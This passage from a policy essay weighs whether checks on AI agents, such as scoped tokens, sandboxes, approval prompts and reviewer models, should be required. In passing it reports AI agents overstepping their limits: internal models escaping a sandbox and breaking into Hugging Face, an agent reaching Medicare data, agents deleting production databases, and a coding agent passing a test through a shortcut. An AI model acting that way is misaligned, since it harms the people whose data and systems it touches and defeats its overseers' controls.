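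If everyone knows in advance who is responsible for which practices, people can see after an accident who skipped theirs. The paper proposes seven practices: test the agent on its task, require approval for risky actions or block them, give the agent cautious defaults, let users see what it is doing, monitor it automatically, make its actions traceable to someone responsible, and keep a way to stop it. Defences against prompt injection aren't on the list. Shavit also warned that people who have to approve too many actions would start rubber-stamping them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment later did.

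He suggested that insurers, parties to private contracts and courts could use such a list, as well as regulators. Three years later, all of them have begun to deal with agents, though mostly without settling on a common list.

### Services that can turn an agent away

A company that controls something others need can make them adopt a security practice, as Twitter and GitHub did when they stopped accepting passwords. An agent needs a model, somewhere to run and services to act on, so model makers, cloud platforms and service providers all have some of this power.

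Although model makers reach the most agents, they often know the least about them. Anthropic and OpenAI can set the defaults in their own coding agents, but a shop that builds a refund agent on their API runs the tools itself. The model maker sees a request to refund 40 pounds without knowing whether the key used for it could also empty the account. A cloud platform that issues the agent's credentials can see what each one allows. The service receiving the request is in the best position to limit access, because it decides which tokens exist. If Railway stopped issuing tokens that cover a whole account, no customer could leave one in a file for an agent to find.

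Few services have gone that far. Stripe still gives new accounts an unrestricted key, and the Model Context Protocol leaves authorisation optional. A service that requires strict tokens could lose developers to a competitor, a problem similar to the one Anderson described in 2001.

A service also has to recognise an agent before it can refuse it, and an agent working in its owner's browser is hard to distinguish from the owner. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a user's Amazon account, alleging that Comet passed itself off as an ordinary browser. In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a provisional order in Amazon's favour, finding that Comet probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon suspended the order. If Amazon eventually wins, services will have a stronger basis for setting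 conditions on agents that enter customers' accounts. They could use it to demand narrow permissions or to keep out a competitor's shopping assistant.

### What card networks require

The card industry has enforced private security rules through contracts since 2004, when Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies introduced the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A shop that takes cards has a contract with a bank, the bank has one with the card network, and the network makes the bank responsible for the shop's compliance. After thieves stole card data from the American retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's banks more than $13 million. The banks took the money from Genesco, which sued Visa to get it back.

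Even penalties of that size didn't make everyone comply. Verizon's 2020 *Payment Security Report* found that only 27.9% of the organisations it assessed had maintained full compliance in 2019. PCI DSS still became a standard that every shop knows it is supposed to follow, and Nevada later wrote it into state law.

Revilla, who founded the open-source payments project jPOS, complains in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era* that the current version of PCI DSS, 4.0.1, doesn't mention agents, although companies that run payment systems already use them to query databases and change code. The omission may matter less than he suggests, because under the same version, companies must give application and system accounts only the privileges they need, and those accounts presumably include an agent's. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* do cover agents, but as high-level advice for companies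 to consider.

Visa has been more specific about agents that shop. In October 2025 it announced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops tell approved agents from malicious bots. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets agents for trust and reliability before it approves them. Visa tells developers that the company behind an agent must also meet security requirements and enter the agent in a registry. When an agent requests a customer's payment credentials, Visa checks the agent's signature, so it can refuse unregistered agents.

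This is the clearest example so far of a gatekeeper setting terms for agents. It resembles the early spread of API authentication, since the signature establishes which agent is making the request, but a properly registered agent can still buy the wrong thing. In September, Digital Transactions (2026) reported that payments companies were still looking for ways to enforce spending controls on agents and prevent unauthorised purchases. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has set up a task force on agents and may add "Know Your Agent" checks, which resemble banks' "Know Your Customer" checks at least in name.

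Shops are waiting for someone to decide who pays when an agent makes a mistake. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at British online retailers. Most were preparing for agents as customers, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

### What buyers can ask for

When a bank buys an AI support agent, it typically sends the seller a long security questionnaire and asks for an auditor's report. Sellers would rather pass one audit than satisfy every customer separately. This is largely why SOC 2, an audit of a company's security controls, became routine for American firms selling software to other businesses, although no law requires it.

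AIUC-1 attempts to do the same for agents. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), attached the July 2026 edition to its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. In that edition, each requirement comes with controls a company should have and, in many cases, others it may add.

| Check on an agent | Status in AIUC-1 |
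|---|---|
| Limit its data access to what the task needs | Should |
| Allow only approved tools and validate the details of each call | Should |
| Limit the rate of calls and cap transactions | Should |
| Log every tool call | Should |
| Have outside experts test its tool calls every three months | Should |
| Require human approval for sensitive actions | May |
| Run its code in a sandbox | May |
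| Give each agent its own verifiable identity | May |
| Grant permissions for one subtask at a time | May |

The requirements make approval prompts optional, although companies now rely on them most, and the core controls include task-based limits, which few companies enforce. That seems sensible because people are poor reviewers. Making sandboxes optional is harder to defend for an agent that writes and runs its own commands. None of the requirements covers reversing an agent's action, so a service could qualify without anything like Railway's 48-hour delay.

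AIUC illustrates the standard with a refund agent much like the shop's. The seller shows an auditor which tools the agent can use, its transaction limits and the records of its calls. An independent tester then tries to make the agent issue unauthorised refunds or read restricted data. This is much better than a questionnaire, because the tester can find a rule that exists on paper but doesn't work. But the standard doesn't set the transaction limit itself, so if a shop had a cap of 5,000 pounds per refund, the auditor would have to judge whether that was reasonable.

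The standard also departs from a recommendation in OpenAI's 2023 paper to show users the agent's reasoning so that they can spot mistakes. AIUC instead advises keeping records of tool calls, permissions and approvals, and treating the model's own explanation as unverified, because the reasoning a model displays may not match how it reached its decision.

AIUC earns money from certification. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps an applicant fix gaps and then runs the technical tests. Outside auditors assess the controls, but AIUC issues the certificate. Anderson's warning about vendors who pay their own evaluator applies here, since a certifier that wants its standard to spread has some reason to be lenient. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assessors could create "correlated false confidence".

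It also concedes that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a particular customer has set the agent up properly. This is a serious limitation, because the customer usually decides which accounts to connect. A certificate for Cursor, for example, would not have revealed the token in PocketOS's files.

Buyers who prefer their own questions can easily take them from a catalogue of controls. Secure Controls Framework's *AI Agent Limitations* (2026), one of 1,534 controls in a widely shared list, says agents should have minimal permissions and contact only the systems their task needs. In Cequence's survey, only a third of organisations limited agents to the access they needed, which suggests that many buyers either don't ask about this or accept a weak answer.

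### Insurers: exclusions first, conditions later

Insurers helped spread multi-factor login by refusing to cover companies without it. With AI, much of their early effort has instead gone into excluding losses from their policies altogether.

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports that a review found 4,078 state-level filings of such exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These are filings, not policies, so one insurer operating in many states can account for dozens. Erin Kenneally, an insurance specialist quoted in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), warns that an insurer may file an exclusion without using it.

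The ISO wording also matters less for software agents than the count suggests. Its broadest version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A deleted database usually doesn't count as damaged property under a general liability policy, so PocketOS would probably have had no claim even without the exclusion.

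The insurer Berkley introduced a much broader exclusion in 2025 for policies covering professional mistakes and claims against company directors. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*, exclusions of this type can remove cover even for claims that a company had inadequate AI controls or oversight. An insurer that won't pay for an agent's mistake has no reason to ask whether the agent has a spending limit. The exclusion leaves the loss with the company, which might make the company more careful, but only if it has noticed the exclusion, and Kenneally says most companies haven't.

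Cyber insurance is more relevant to agents. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (August 2026) reported, after interviews with executives and analysts, that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying existing wording instead of adding exclusions. QBE, for instance, still covers ordinary cyber incidents caused by AI. The difficult cases involve no attacker. A company might give an agent network access to fix security flaws, and the agent might exploit one, move through the company's systems and expose private data. Many policies assume a break-in, but here the company granted the access. Some in the industry are discussing exclusions for losses when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

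Some insurers have started to look at companies' controls on their agents. Snape reports in *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* that they are watching whether agents have least privilege, whether anything checks high-impact actions such as deleting data, and whether the company can see what its agents do. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes an adviser who says his peers are cautiously exploring access controls as a factor. This is still some way from refusing to insure a company whose agent can delete its backups.

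An insurer that did set conditions would have to check them. Travelers learned only after an attack that a customer had overstated its use of multi-factor login. The scope of an agent's token is harder to describe on a form than login practices are. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a possible solution. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk. It would then pay for losses from the bad calls it missed, which no seller of reviewer models is publicly known to do now.

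Insurers also have little claims history to use in setting prices. Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to insurers, examined 357 public AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them, or 92%. She argues that multi-factor login and software updates can't establish whether an authorised AI system made an appropriate decision. She assessed the incidents against conventional security controls, not spending limits or policy checks, so the figure doesn't show whether the checks described here would have helped. Her sample also includes harmful text and invented legal citations as well as agents' actions.

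### Standards without a finished standard

Shared standards give buyers, insurers and courts something to refer to. In January 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposed extending OAuth with credentials for agents and translating users' plain-language permissions into settings that an auditor can inspect. That December, OWASP published a ranked list of security risks for AI agents, with tool misuse second and abuse of identity and privilege third.

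The IETF has several competing drafts. One of them, *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026), is meant to stop agents from running as their users with full access to an API key. It was set to expire on 17 September 2026, because these drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. Anyone can submit a draft, so its existence is little evidence of support. The working group's adoption of Kasselman and colleagues' draft is stronger evidence. NIST's voluntary project on agent identity is still at the comment stage.

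OAuth was easier to standardise because its specification could mostly record what already worked. People are writing standards for agents while companies are still working out good practice. Agreement on how an agent identifies itself seems likely to come first, since that is a technical format, whereas nobody can standardise how large a refund a particular shop should allow.

### What a court might expect

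A court can decide that a precaution was necessary even if hardly anyone in the industry took it. In the classic American case, the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so they missed weather forecasts broadcast that day that would have persuaded a careful captain to seek shelter. Other tugs that received the forecasts sought shelter.

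The tugs' owner argued that tug companies didn't generally supply radios. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence because a whole industry may lag behind. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". But the trial judge had found that radios were close to universal on such tugs, mostly because the captains brought their own. It's easier to condemn a company for lacking a cheap device when most of its competitors' crews already use one.

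Hand later put the test as a formula, in a 1947 case about another barge. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, leaving it out is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the shop's agent emails its customer list to a fraudster, which would cost customers 100,000 pounds. The expected loss is 1,000 pounds a year. A rule that lets the agent write only to the customer it is helping might cost 300 pounds a year to maintain, so a court using this test should find the shop negligent if it had no such rule. An approval prompt for every email could easily cost more than 1,000 pounds a year in staff time, and might not work. Precise numbers are rarely available, but cheap, narrow limits are easier to justify under the formula than constant supervision.

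No court seems to have applied this reasoning to an agent yet. People most often cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The ruling makes it hard for a company to blame its software, but the chatbot only gave information, so the tribunal didn't have to decide which checks an agent needs before it acts.

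Courts may be slow to answer that question because many software contracts limit what a customer can claim, and American negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, says there is no leading case on the new AI exclusions. She expects disputes to start when insurers deny claims.

### Which checks have the best chance

Earlier security practices spread best when the harm was visible, adoption took little money or effort, someone could refuse to deal with non-adopters, outsiders could verify adoption, and the first adopter benefited. The harm from agents is fairly visible, since the deletion of a database in nine seconds is easy to understand. The individual checks differ greatly in how well they meet the other four conditions.

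| Check | Benefit to the first adopter | Can outsiders see it? | Who could insist on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped, short-lived tokens | Immediate | The service can | Services, cloud platforms |
| Verifiable agent identity | Small until services ask for it | The service can | Payment networks, services |
| Policy checks | Immediate | Only through an audit or test | Buyers, insurers |
| Reviewer models | Immediate | Only through an audit or test | Model makers, buyers |
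| Detailed logs | Mostly after an incident | Only through an audit | Buyers, insurers |
| Delayed deletion | Immediate for the service's customers | A customer can try it | Customers |

Scoped tokens are the most likely of these checks to become expected without a law. Like SSH, they protect a company that uses them even if others don't, and the service can see what each token covers. Delayed deletion is similar, though it suits databases better than bookings or payments that have to go through at once.

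Agent identity has the same adoption problem that Ozment and Schechter described with signed email. While most agents are unsigned, a shop that rejects unsigned agents loses customers, so an agent's maker gains little by signing. Visa may have found a way round this by bundling identity with access to payment credentials, which the maker of a shopping agent wants from the first day.

Policy checks are harder to spread because each company has to write its own rules, though a payments company could supply a sensible starting limit for refunds.

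Outsiders can't see most of an oversight layer. A customer talking to the shop's agent can't tell whether a reviewer model checks the agent's refunds or whether anyone reads the log. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that even experts outside an AI company have this trouble, and that independent evaluators should work inside the companies with access like that of employees. In March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after internal models escaped a sandbox and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

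The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators. This could work for a few large companies, but it isn't practical to station an expert at every shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds. For smaller companies, a quarterly test of the kind AIUC-1 requires is more realistic.

Harm to third parties is probably the hardest problem. The stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list had no contract with OpenClaw, no say in Andrew's settings and no way of knowing that an agent was involved. The open-source maintainer didn't choose AISI's network controls either. Buyers ask for protection for themselves, and an operator's own losses give it little reason to protect strangers. Liability insurance could help if insurers continue to cover these claims, because they would then have a reason to care about strangers' losses. Courts could also help if victims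 can find out whose agent harmed them, which is a good argument for verifiable identity even where no payment is involved.

### How much law there already is

Ordinary law still applies to the shop's refund agent. British and European data protection rules require the shop to secure personal data whether a person or an agent handles it, and the customer can still claim under her contract. These laws set results or general duties, but they don't require the shop to use a 50-pound limit, a sandbox or a reviewer model.

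Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer, because it requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also asks companies to guard against people trusting a machine too readily. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A coding or refund agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so the requirement doesn't cover most of the agents described here.

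The largest AI developers face more pressure. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company may not feel free to ignore a voluntary promise to a government that can also regulate it and buy from it. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluators. These measures all concern developers' own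 systems and models. They might have caught the weak controls behind the Medicare breach, but an auditor at Anthropic has no reason to check the tokens on a customer's laptop.

Bank supervisors can ask about these checks. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance of June 2026 covers least privilege for agents, transaction limits, points where a person must approve an action, and ways to shut agents down, according to AIUC's response. The Board can't bind banks, but national supervisors often build its recommendations into their own expectations. In Britain, the Payments Association wants the financial regulator's Mills Review to address purchases by agents.

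Australia may act because of the Medicare breach. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects were minor but called the breach itself "completely unacceptable", and Information Age reported in November that the government was planning a crackdown on AI. Existing computer-crime law fits such a case badly because it generally requires that someone intended the unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI is reported to have asked the agent to break in.

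## Should these checks be required by default?

A default requirement could take two forms. In the weaker one, a platform or service switches the checks on for every new agent and lets the customer switch them off, as Stripe does for keys that a developer tags as belonging to an agent. In the stronger one, a company is not allowed to deploy an agent without the checks, and a platform, card network, insurer or regulator can reject any agent that lacks them.

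The weaker form does little damage if it is a mistake, because anyone it doesn't suit can opt out. Many people do, though, including many Claude Code users. The stronger form doesn't let anyone opt out, so its supporters need to be more selective about which checks to include. If it required every component of an oversight layer, a shop would have to pay for a reviewer model even when its agent can only tell people the shop's opening hours.

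The most demanding official advice so far is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to make it stop and consult a person when it is uncertain. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this last limit would rule out many agents already in use, including any that handle customers' medical or financial records.

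### A check that pays for everyone except its buyer

Suppose a company's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a serious incident, which would cost the company $500,000 and its customers $1 million. A check would prevent 80% of such incidents. The check would cost $20,000 a year, including staff time and any legitimate work it blocks.

The company's expected saving is 0.02 × 0.8 × 500,000, or 8,000 dollars a year. The check costs 20,000, so the company makes the right financial decision for itself by declining it. But the check would also have saved its customers 16,000, bringing the total saving to 24,000, which is 4,000 more than the check costs. This is the mismatch that Anderson described, and it is the best reason for a requirement.

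If *p* is the yearly chance of an incident, *e* the share of incidents the check prevents, *F* the company's loss, *C* the customers' loss and *k* the yearly cost, the company buys the check on its own when

*p* × *e* × *F* > *k*,

and the check is worth having for everyone when

*p* × *e* × (*F* + *C*) > *k*.

With the figures above, the check is worth having once the chance of an incident exceeds about 1.7%, but the company buys it only if the chance exceeds 5%. A requirement is therefore useful when the chance is between about 1.7% and 5%. Below that range the requirement wastes money, and above it the company would have bought the check anyway.

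A modest change in either estimate makes the check cost more than it saves. If the chance of an incident is 1%, the check saves 12,000 dollars and costs 20,000. At the original 2%, a check that prevents 60% of incidents saves only 18,000. Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for real agents, and the measured miss rates of a single product's reviewer have ranged from 7% to 70%, so a regulator who wrote such a rule today would be guessing at both the chance of an incident and the share of incidents the check prevents.

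Further layers are harder to justify than the first. Suppose the company already has the check, which cuts the yearly chance to 0.4%, and a second check would catch 80% of what the first misses. The second would save 4,800 dollars a year, and that estimate is probably too high because two checks often miss the same things. The six agencies recommend several overlapping layers, which makes sense for a power grid, but most companies couldn't justify a second 20,000-dollar layer on these figures.

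An opponent of the requirement could propose making the company pay for its customers' losses instead. If customers recovered three-quarters of the million dollars they lost, the company's expected saving from the check would rise to 20,000 dollars, enough to cover the cost of the check. The company could also look for a cheaper check, which a fixed requirement might not allow.

This works well for customers who have a contract and a provable loss, but badly for outsiders such as the stranger on the gym's waiting list. A start-up with 100,000 dollars in the bank can't pay a million in damages, and its insurer may have excluded the claim. The case for requiring these checks is therefore strongest where outsiders bear the loss and are unlikely to recover it.

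### Now, or once the technology settles?

Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara says companies that put off limiting their agents seldom get round to it. Old MongoDB installations stayed open for years after the default changed. Zorz reports that three in four organisations in Illumio's survey had at least one security problem or warning sign involving AI in the past year. About a quarter said AI had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares said it had reached data it shouldn't have seen or started an unapproved action.

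The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case that helps explain why limits get harder to add. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only on the first day. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent made them. By that point, anyone who wants to narrow the agent's access has to find out which other agents would stop working.

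The case for waiting is that early rules may fix the wrong practice in place. Rescorla writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that good practice for agents is still changing quickly and will probably take years to reach an acceptable level. He has seen a sensible security measure harm its early adopters, having co-written the study that found signing DNS records could make a site unreachable.

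A rule drafted in 2023 would probably have required a person to approve an agent's risky actions. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers has since shown that such approval can be worth little. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic's researchers as warning that rules of this kind "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells a product that replaces approval prompts, but the evidence on tired reviewers supports the warning.

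Bad rules also tend to stay in place. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, compares withdrawing security advice to declassifying a document, since the person who does it takes on all of the downside and gets none of the benefit. In his example, websites kept adding rules about password length, symbols and regular changes, although password strength doesn't protect a user who types the password into a fake site.

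Much of this objection goes away if the requirement describes a result rather than a method. A rule that customers must be able to recover a deleted database for 48 hours leaves the service free to choose how, and it will still be useful if agents change completely. A requirement for a person to approve every deletion would already look dated. Least privilege is also an old idea that existing standards already cover. Reviewer models are harder to standardise because their makers still change them every few months and nobody has agreed on how to test them. It would be reasonable to require narrow credentials and recoverable deletion now and leave reviewer models optional.

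### Does a compulsory check protect anyone?

Supporters point out that a limit outside the model still works when the model is wrong. Rescorla recommends planning for the worst case by treating the model as entirely malicious. The damage an agent can do then depends mainly on what it has access to. This assumption covers hidden flaws in the model, badly worded instructions and planted instructions, so the company doesn't have to know which it will face.

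Willison reached a similar conclusion in August 2026 for coding agents that might attract an attacker. He agreed with another researcher that the only safe way to run them is in a sandbox. He also advised restricting their network access and keeping cloud credentials and personal folders out of their reach.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) worry about a different kind of check, oversight by the user. They argue that companies rely on users for safety without giving them the means to provide it. They observed a computational biology laboratory testing how well coding agents did ordinary research tasks.

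In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have worked out an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's true average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps.

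No authorisation boundary would have caught this, because the agent was allowed to read the data and write the results. A log would have helped only if somebody read it. Passi and Singh cite another study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The record ran to 7,230 words, so a company could comply with a logging rule by keeping a file that nobody has time to read.

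Passi and Singh argue that people can step in usefully only if they understand what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Builders often add a confirmation button instead, because that is easier than designing a clear account of the agent's work. The person who clicks the button may then become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause. Suppose Priya, the shop's support manager, has to approve 200 refunds a day, and one that the log shows she approved turns out to be fraudulent. A rule that only required a human to approve large refunds would let the shop and the agent's maker comply while leaving her to take the blame.

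This is a serious objection to compulsory approval prompts, but a much weaker one to compulsory limits. Passi and Singh recommend restricting the folders and services an agent can use and setting budgets for its tool calls. They want more friction, provided it is placed carefully. They would have builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and have the companies that deploy agents give reviewers the time, training and authority to stop an agent. Their fieldwork can't establish how often oversight fails, but a requirement that ignored those conditions would probably lead to many tired reviewers approving actions without properly checking them.

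Software checks can also give false assurance. If a company halves the risk of each task but then gives the agent twice as many tasks, its total risk is the same as before, even though it is now certified.

### Seconds per day

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that people who ignore security advice are usually being sensible. Following the advice takes a little time from everyone every day, while only a few people would ever have become victims. If a piece of advice lowers the yearly chance of harm by Δ*p* and the harm costs *H*, it is worth following only when

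cost < Δ*p* × *H*.

In his example, an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. Even advice that prevents the attack completely wastes more time than it saves if following it takes each user more than 0.98 seconds a day. He found that phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords, hit about 0.37% of users a year. At 10 hours a victim, the average loss is 2.2 minutes per user a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long.

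Approval prompts are harder to justify by the same test. Suppose a developer answers 50 prompts a day at five seconds each, which takes about 16 hours over 230 working days. If a serious mistake by the agent takes 40 hours to repair, the prompts have to prevent two mistakes every five years to save as much time as they take. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the agent would have to attempt about three such mistakes a year for the prompts to prevent enough of them.

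Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, also object to frequent prompts, though they work for Cursor, which offers a reviewer to use instead.

Herley's argument only partly applies to agents. His phishing calculation counts the time that victims lose, and he noted that banks usually refunded the stolen money. With agents, much of the harm can fall on people who never saw the prompt. A developer who skips the prompt saves a few seconds but puts customers' data at risk, so skipping it may be rational for the developer and still bad overall. Herley's test adds up costs and benefits across the whole population, so it has to include the customers.

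He also concedes that most of the advice has some benefit and that researchers lack figures on how often many attacks succeed. The same is true of agents. But his objection is about human attention, and a token's scope or a refund limit requires almost no attention once set.

Small developers worry about the burden of setting the rules, because the cost of writing and maintaining them doesn't shrink much with the size of the business. Suppose a firm is a tenth the size of the one in the earlier example, and an incident would cost it and its customers 150,000 dollars. The same check would save 2,400 dollars a year. Requiring it at a cost of 20,000 dollars a year would be absurd, and the firm might reasonably give up on agents while a larger competitor went ahead.

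Exempting small firms would be simple but unwise, because two people can run an agent with access to a million medical records. A better option is for a platform to do the work once for all its customers. If a payments company builds a refund limit into every new API key and 10,000 shops use it, each shop's share of the cost could be a few dollars. Let's Encrypt cut the cost of web encryption in much the same way. But large platforms can meet such a requirement more easily than new ones, and may not object if it keeps rivals out.

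### Making the database safe for every caller

Others would change the tools an agent uses rather than the agent itself. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes how the company Prisma redesigned its software, which developers use to connect programs to databases and to change how those databases store information. He calls the well-known deletions "tool failures". In his view, the makers of database tools have always assumed that users know what they are doing and blamed them when they lost data, and agents run into the same hazards faster.

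Prisma had created some of those hazards itself. Older versions had a command for wiping the whole database to start again during development, and they displayed a suggestion to run it when the database got into a state they couldn't handle. Other tools printed a warning and then named the option that would skip it. Agents trying to finish a task often did what the message suggested. Madden links to a case in which an agent asked to change one field ended up deleting 87 tables, because a settings file pointed to the live database and the tool never checked.

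Prisma 8 has no command for wiping the database. The developer or the agent edits a description of what the database should contain, and Prisma works out the changes. Each database stores a marker showing which version of the description it matches, and each planned set of changes specifies the version it starts from. If the two differ, Prisma does not run the changes, which stops an agent that has connected to the wrong database. A quicker command for development databases stops when a change would destroy data and lists what would be deleted.

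The redesign guards against a tired engineer's mistakes as much as an agent's, without anyone having to detect which of them is typing. Railway's 48-hour delay does the same. Neither requires judging what the user meant, which is the task reviewer models do worst.

The quicker command still has an option to accept the listed losses, and an agent that used to follow the old error messages might well use it. The company says that anyone who wants to empty the database must first empty the description, where a reviewer would see the change, but this helps only if somebody reviews the agent's edits. Madden also admits that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma plans to offer a service that makes the changes itself, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs those credentials. The service will work with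 databases that Prisma hosts, so the company also has a commercial interest in it.

Requiring services to run these checks would be most efficient where a few services have many customers. The requirement wouldn't cover an old database on a company's own server, and a database can't verify that the customer wanted a particular record deleted. In those cases, the limit has to be placed around the agent.

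### Would ordinary incentives be enough?

Timothy B. Lee argued in mid-2025 that companies already know how to keep AI agents under control. His Understanding AI article, *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, was a reply to people who fear that humans will gradually hand over power to AI. It wasn't about default requirements, but if he is right, there is much less need for them.

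Lee expects least privilege to work better with agents than with employees. An employee does many jobs in a week and needs access for all of them. A company can instead create a separate copy of an agent for each task, put it in a sandbox with only the files it needs, and delete that copy if the work is poor. The results then go through the safeguards that companies built for human mistakes. Software teams, for example, keep old versions, run automatic tests, have an experienced colleague review changes, and may release them to 1% of users first.

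He also doubts that competition will force companies to drop these reviews. Banks and hospitals could already move much faster with less bureaucracy, but they choose not to because a serious mistake would harm them more than the delay does. A video game start-up could be right to skip formal review and a large hospital system could be right to spend months on it, so a single requirement would not suit both.

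Lee admits that some organisations will supervise their agents badly, and expects them to learn by trial and error. A reader objected that people defer to systems they believe are expert. Lee replied in the comments on Understanding AI that lawyers had got into trouble for filing unchecked AI text, and that the profession had learned to check it.

Learning works in this example because the court knows who signed the filing and can punish that lawyer within weeks. If an agent harms a stranger who never finds out whose agent it was, the agent's owner learns nothing. Lee himself gave Claude Code blanket permission for many commands because he couldn't follow its requests and found them annoying. Few organisations enforce least privilege so far, which may mean that they are still learning or that the learning has stalled.

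Readers also objected that a sandbox contains an agent only until the agent is clever enough to break out. OpenAI's internal models later broke out of one in the Hugging Face incident. A sandbox still stops most ordinary mistakes, but it shouldn't be the last line of defence against the most capable models.

A related argument, that better models will need fewer checks, has some merit. Anthropic's latest models resisted almost every planted attack without any permission checks. In the worked example, the requirement would no longer be worthwhile if a better model cut the chance of an incident from 2% to 1%.

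But people give better agents more to do. If a new model makes a tenth as many serious mistakes per tool call, but its owner lets it make thirty times as many calls, the number of serious mistakes triples. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. New users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

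Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for less experienced users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they still supervise the agent, but differently. That is plausible, though an interruption comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent. Passi and Singh expect reliable agents to be harder to oversee, because people relax when a system is nearly always right.

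*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's capability and its level of supervision as separate choices, since a developer can make even a very strong agent consult its user before each action. A better model is therefore a reason to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a check again, and the result could support either requiring the check or dropping it.

Companies on both sides of this argument have a commercial interest in it. Illumio favours limits on access and sells products that impose them. Anthropic and Cursor criticise constant approval and offer reviewer models, while Prisma wants safer databases and sells database hosting. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body set up by the large AI developers. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) makes the companies that deploy agents responsible for sandboxing them, limiting their access and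 monitoring them. That is convenient for the developers, but the deployers do usually decide which accounts to connect. The cyber security agencies have nothing to sell, but nobody blames them when caution leads a company to give up a useful agent.

### A requirement that rises with the stakes

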